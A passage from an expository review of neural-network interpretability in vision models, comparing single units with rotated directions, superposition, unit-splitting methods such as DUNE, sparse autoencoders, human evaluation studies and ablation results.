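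They suggest this happens because a network first learns simple cues that are loosely related to the categories. For example, blue makes a fish more likely. Further training replaces these detectors with more complex ones that classify better but are harder for people to recognize. Their examples fit this account, with easily recognizable patterns after the first epoch and more obscure ones after the last, but they chose those examples from the units whose scores had dropped most.

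No humans took the test on units from different training epochs. DreamSim may favour units that respond to colour, because the top images for such a unit look similar overall. Human scores might therefore decline less than DreamSim's.

Zhou and colleagues had followed an AlexNet during training on Places205. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or 2.6 million images, which is roughly one epoch. In both networks, then, many units became recognizable very early. Units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer did not generally start as texture detectors and later become object detectors. Some did change what they detected. Two units first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other airplanes.

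The SemanticLens measures also mostly declined with longer training on the 26 categories. Between epochs 39 and 399, clarity fell from 45.7 to 43.3 in ResNet-34 and from 36.4 to 33.8 in VGG-13 with batch normalization. In VGG-13 without batch normalization, it barely changed (42.2 to 42.7). Yet on the full ImageNet dataset, a more extensively trained version of ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard one. The paper points out this contradiction and suggests that networks may memorize the small dataset instead of learning general patterns. The two ResNet-50 versions also differ in ways other than training length, so comparing them can't show that longer training made the units clearer.

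## Is the single unit the right thing to interpret?

Every method so far describes single units, but combinations of units can be described too. A layer with 256 units outputs 256 numbers at each position of an image. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, and each unit is one axis of that space. A researcher can also pick any other direction in the space, by adding up the units' activations with chosen weights, and treat the sum as if it were a unit. The sum has its own top-activating images, and people can name it or take the two-choice test on it.

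In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued that single units have no advantage over weighted sums of units. They found that the images scoring highest along random directions had as much in common as the top images for single units. If that is true in general, a list of unit labels describes an arbitrary choice of axes.

### What happens when the axes rotate?

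Zhou and colleagues tested the claim by rotating a layer. A rotation replaces all the units with new directions at right angles to one another, without losing any information. Take two units, one that responds to dogs (activation *a*₁) and one that responds to cars (*a*₂). A rotation by 45 degrees gives

*r*₁ = 0.71*a*₁ + 0.71*a*₂

*r*₂ = −0.71*a*₁ + 0.71*a*₂

| Photograph | Dog unit *a*₁ | Car unit *a*₂ | *r*₁ | *r*₂ |
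|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 0 |

The first rotated direction responds equally to dogs and cars, so no single name fits it. But the sum 0.71*r*₁ − 0.71*r*₂ recovers the dog unit's activation, and the next layer can compute that sum with its weights. A rotated network can therefore classify exactly as well as the original.

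Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Network Dissection found 80% fewer unique detectors among the rotated directions than among the units. The number fell steadily as the rotation grew from partial to full. It also dropped clearly in ten repetitions on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet.

They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They kept the convolutional layers of the Places365 network fixed and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

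The disagreement with the 2013 study may come from how each study judged the directions. The best head detector that Zhou and colleagues found in the rotated layer had top images that looked very consistent, but it overlapped less with labelled heads across the whole dataset than the best single unit did. A few top images can therefore make a random direction seem clearer than it is.

The experiment shows that units are special, since a typical direction matches far fewer concepts. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, mention the usual explanation, that functions such as the ReLU act on each unit separately. A ReLU can set a dog unit's weak responses to other things to zero, but a ReLU on *r*₁ could not separate dogs from cars. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier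 for training to rotate the axes, which would explain why batch normalization reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet.

But the experiment compares units only with random directions, so it doesn't show that units are the best choice. A random direction in a 256-dimensional space mixes all the units, with a typical weight of about 1/16 each. If the clearest dog detector is a sum of three particular units, a random rotation will almost never produce it.

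### Three features in two units

Superposition gives a reason to expect that some of the clearest directions are not units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe how two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are cats, cars and flowers, with these directions:

- cat: (0.5, 0.87)
- car: (0.5, −0.87)
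- flower: (−1, 0)

The first number is unit 1's activation and the second is unit 2's. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the corresponding component of the feature's direction, adding the products and applying a ReLU.

| What the image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat readout | Car readout | Flower readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
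| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the readout is perfect, because the ReLU removes the negative values that the other two directions pick up. With two features present, each readout is only half as strong as it should be. An image with all three looks the same to the next layer as an image with none. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. (A layer's activations after its ReLU can't be negative, so real layers need other arrangements, but they face the same trade-off.)

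Unit 1 responds equally to cats and cars, so it is polysemantic. A researcher who looks only at its top images would miss that the direction (0.5, 0.87) responds to cats but not to cars.

However, a polysemantic unit doesn't prove that a layer uses superposition. In the earlier example, *r*₁ responded to two unrelated things even though the layer had only two features and two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap, not by how single units respond. If the axes have merely rotated, the layer has no more features than units, and a researcher can make each feature clear by choosing better axes. Superposition leaves the researcher with more work because there are more features than units to describe.

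### Are learned directions clearer than units?

Klindt and colleagues searched for better directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used the *k*-means algorithm to group images with similar activation patterns, and took the average pattern of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five top images were to one another, using LPIPS, an older similarity measure. The 256 directions from *k*-means scored higher on average than the layer's 256 units. They also scored higher than directions from several other methods, including an early sparse autoencoder.

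In an automated two-choice test, the program also predicted activations better for these directions than for units, including when the queries were less extreme. The difference was largest when the program measured similarity by colour alone and smaller when it used category.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. An algorithm that groups images by similar activations will naturally produce directions whose top images look alike. Klindt and colleagues also chose an early layer because their measure agreed with human answers only in early layers, and only moderately there.

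In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the most important units of an AlexNet with its most important principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Participants in their user study found the components significantly easier to interpret. A few components also accounted for much of the variation in activation, so a researcher would have fewer things to describe.

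The largest comparison with people is by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. In three experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 answers in versions of the two-choice test. The experiments covered 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16, each paired with a learned direction from the same layer:

1. For each unit, the researchers collected the 300 images that activated it most.
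2. They recorded the activations of the whole layer on these images and used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate them as sums of ten patterns. This method allows only positive weights, so patterns can add up but never cancel.
3. Of the ten patterns, they chose the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

Each participant saw either units or learned directions. Those who saw learned directions predicted activations better in all the experiments, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. The advantage remained in a version of the test that limited how much participants could use the images' subject matter as a shortcut.

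The procedure favours the learned directions in two ways. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the chosen pattern may cover only the cats, so the new direction is clearer but leaves out the unit's response to cars. The researchers also ranked only 2,900 images for each direction, the 2,500 that activated the original unit most and the 400 that activated it least. A direction that responds to something else in the other 47,100 validation images would therefore look clearer than it is. The study is good evidence that a clearer direction exists near many units, but it doesn't test whether a full set of such directions could describe a layer.

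The choice between units and directions also changed which network came out ahead. With learned directions, ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG-16, but with units the difference did not show. Colin and colleagues explain this by measuring how far each learned direction *d* spreads over the *p* units of its layer:

alignment = (√*p* − Σ|*d*ᵢ| / √Σ*d*ᵢ²) / (√*p* − 1)

In a layer with four units, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) has an alignment of 1 because it is a single unit, while (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. Directions in ResNet-50 were less aligned with units than those in VGG-16, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of more superposition. But rotating the axes would also lower the alignment, and ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which Zhou and colleagues suspect causes such a rotation. Either way, comparing networks by their units may partly measure how well their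 features line up with units.

### Splitting a unit into its meanings

Another approach keeps the units but splits the polysemantic ones. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) does this in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, where unit 1660, for example, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower.

The method first looks for units that matter to at least two image categories. Many of these have one meaning, such as a dog detector used for several breeds. To distinguish them from polysemantic units, the program checks which units in the preceding layer cause the activation for each category. Two breeds of dog should activate the unit through mostly the same inputs, while clocks and cauliflower should not. The program compares the two lists of inputs by cosine similarity and classifies the unit as polysemantic if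 the result is below 0.5, as it was for unit 1660, which scored 0.47.

The program then sorts the unit's inputs into three groups: those that matter mainly for clocks (*E*₁), those that matter mainly for cauliflower (*E*₂), and the rest (*S*). It replaces the unit with two new ones that receive *E*₁ + *S* and *E*₂ + *S*. Because *S* now counts twice, a third unit receives only *S*, and the network subtracts it:

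(*E*₁ + *S*) + (*E*₂ + *S*) − *S* = *E*₁ + *E*₂ + *S*

The total equals the original activation, so the network's output doesn't change. The table shows the average activation of the new units, as a percentage of the original unit's activation, for all the polysemantic units in the layer.

| Images of | First new unit | Second new unit | Subtracted unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 114% | −9% | 0% |
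| Second category | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each new unit responds to one category and hardly at all to the other. Synthetic images made for the two halves of unit 1660 also looked more like a clock and a cauliflower, although some cauliflower texture remained in the clock. The two meanings evidently reached the unit through largely separate connections. The method handles only two meanings at a time, though, and it needs category labels, so it would miss a unit that mixes fur with gravel if neither belongs to a particular category.

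*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits. For each image patch that strongly activates a unit, the program multiplies every input by its weight to measure that input's contribution. It then groups patches with similar contributions, and the number of groups follows from the data. Each group gets its own new unit. If an input matters clearly more to some groups than to others, only those groups' units receive its weight. Otherwise, the program divides the weight equally, so an input with a weight of 0.6 that matters equally to three groups gives each new unit 0.2. The new weights add up to the old ones, so the new units' activations again sum to the original activation.

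The program splits each unit separately, so several of the new units in a layer may detect the same thing. The new units also tend to be weakly active on many images, and their activations can be negative, which makes it harder to tell when a feature is present.

### Do sparse autoencoders give clearer features?

A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of directions for the whole layer, one for each feature, rather than dividing individual units. It approximates the layer's activations by adding up the directions of the few active features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalizes the number of active features or fixes it. If a layer uses superposition, researchers hope that each learned feature will correspond to one of the network's own.

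In their 2024 survey, Zimmermann and colleagues used the Machine Interpretability Score to compare two kinds of sparse autoencoder with the original layer and found no systematic difference. The test was only exploratory, and because the score compares whole images, it may miss a gain for features that respond to a small part of an image.

Later results suggest that much depends on the type of sparse autoencoder. Bağcı and colleagues compared several types with their own method and with the original units in the last layer of DINOv2. "Coherence" measures how similar a feature's top images are. "One-concept prediction" measures how well a single concept predicts the feature's activation over the whole dataset. The last column gives ImageNet accuracy after the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

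| Features | Coherence | One-concept prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Principal components | 33.0 | 14.5 | 81.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder, basic design | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder, JumpReLU | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, Matching Pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

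The basic design, one of the two that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested, did no better than the units. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, and Matching Pursuit picks features one after another to explain what is still missing. Both had much clearer features than the original layer but lost some accuracy. JumpReLU kept almost all of the network's accuracy, but its features were no clearer than the units.

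DUNE came first on both measures. The coherence score may favour it, because the score measures similarity using DINOv2's activations and DUNE groups patches by activations inside the same network. Three vision-language models that judged the top images ranked DUNE second of 12 methods and the original units ninth.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is more sceptical. It examines 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, vision network and dataset. All of them rebuilt the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation, but the language model's explanations predicted the features' activations poorly:

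| Type | Share of features active at once | Average correlation between predicted and real activation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee features that are easy to explain. However, an autoencoder with half of its features active at once is hardly sparse, so the first row is weak evidence of how well a well-tuned one could perform. The table also has no scores for the original units, which might have done worse. The check with people covered only 14 images, and the correlation between the program's scores and the participants' was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

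A high score doesn't show whether a feature comes from the network or from the sparse autoencoder. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders could barely change their directions from their random starting values. These autoencoders still scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Sparse-autoencoder features in six vision transformers

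The main study by Colin and colleagues (2026) is the largest test of such features with people, with about 13,400 analysed answers from 377 participants. It compares two vision transformers trained on ImageNet's category labels with four foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses. Of these four, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

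For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in them. In one task they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. The score is based on the clicked point's percentile rank in that photograph's heatmap, scaled so that a point with average activation scores 50 and the most active point scores 100. For example, if the average activation lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile is two thirds of the way from there to the top, so it scores 50 + 50 × 20/30 = 83.

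In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words. CLIP measured how well each description fit the active parts of the nine photographs (plausibility, where chance is 0.19), and a language program measured how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

| Network | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
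| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could locate features well above chance in every network. But all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labelled images, on all three measures of understanding. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it scored lowest on clicking and agreement, so confidence ratings are evidently a poor substitute for testing what people understand.

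The clicking scores depend on the heatmaps, which are estimates, but Colin and colleagues recalculated the scores with a different heatmap method and got broadly the same order. A more serious concern is that all the test images and the autoencoders' training images came from ImageNet. The two supervised networks had learned to tell ImageNet's categories apart, while the foundation models may have clear features for things that rarely appear in ImageNet.

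The study also doesn't compare sparse-autoencoder features with single units, so its results can't show whether people would have understood the units less well. Colin and colleagues chose the features because they expected units to be polysemantic.

Differences between foundation models may depend on how they were trained. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compares DINOv2 with a version adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity. The adjusted version had significantly clearer features than the original or DINOv3.

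### More features to examine

Replacing units with a larger set of features makes the cost problem worse. Colin and colleagues trained autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer has dimensions, which meant 7,680 features for a single layer in five of the six networks. At the 2023 study's price of 15.8 cents per answer, collecting 30 answers for each of ResNet-152's units would cost about $360,000, and testing ten times as many features would cost $3.6 million. Even at the 2026 study's price of 22 cents per feature, testing that many features would cost about $167,000.

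Labels for one autoencoder may not carry over to another, because training the same autoencoder again from a different random start gives somewhat different features. In the comparison by Bağcı and colleagues, matched features from repeated runs had an average similarity of 87% for a type of autoencoder designed to be stable, and less for the others. DUNE reached 92%. A network's units stay the same unless someone retrains it.

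Explaining one decision takes less work, because few features are active at a time. In the 2026 study, each image patch activated only 38 of the 7,680 features. A better set of directions also isn't always larger than the set of units. Klindt and colleagues found clearer directions using as many directions as units, and Dey and colleagues did so using fewer.

### Does the classifier depend on its clearest units?

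A unit or feature that is easy to interpret does little to explain a classifier that doesn't rely on it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how selective each unit was for one category and then switched units off. Selectivity is the difference between a unit's average activation for the category that activates it most and its average for all the others, divided by the sum of the two averages. Averages of 9 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.8. Switching off highly selective units harmed overall accuracy no more than switching off others.

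A unit can be easy to interpret without being selective for one category. A fur detector responds to dozens of animals, so it has low selectivity even if everyone can name what it detects. Overall accuracy is also an insensitive measure of a unit's importance. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on just one of 365 equally common categories, overall accuracy falls by about 0.05 points.

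In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that a unit's selectivity hardly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But removing one unit often substantially reduced accuracy on a few categories, and selectivity predicted those losses well. This fits the later experiment by Bau, Zhu and colleagues in which removing four units made the network much worse at recognizing ski resorts.

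Researchers can run the same kind of test on learned features. Bağcı and colleagues took a photo-captioning program and suppressed the features it relied on most to detect a given object, such as a cake. At several levels of suppression, DUNE's divided units gave more precise control over the captions than the original whole units or sparse autoencoders did, removing the object while keeping more of the rest of the scene.
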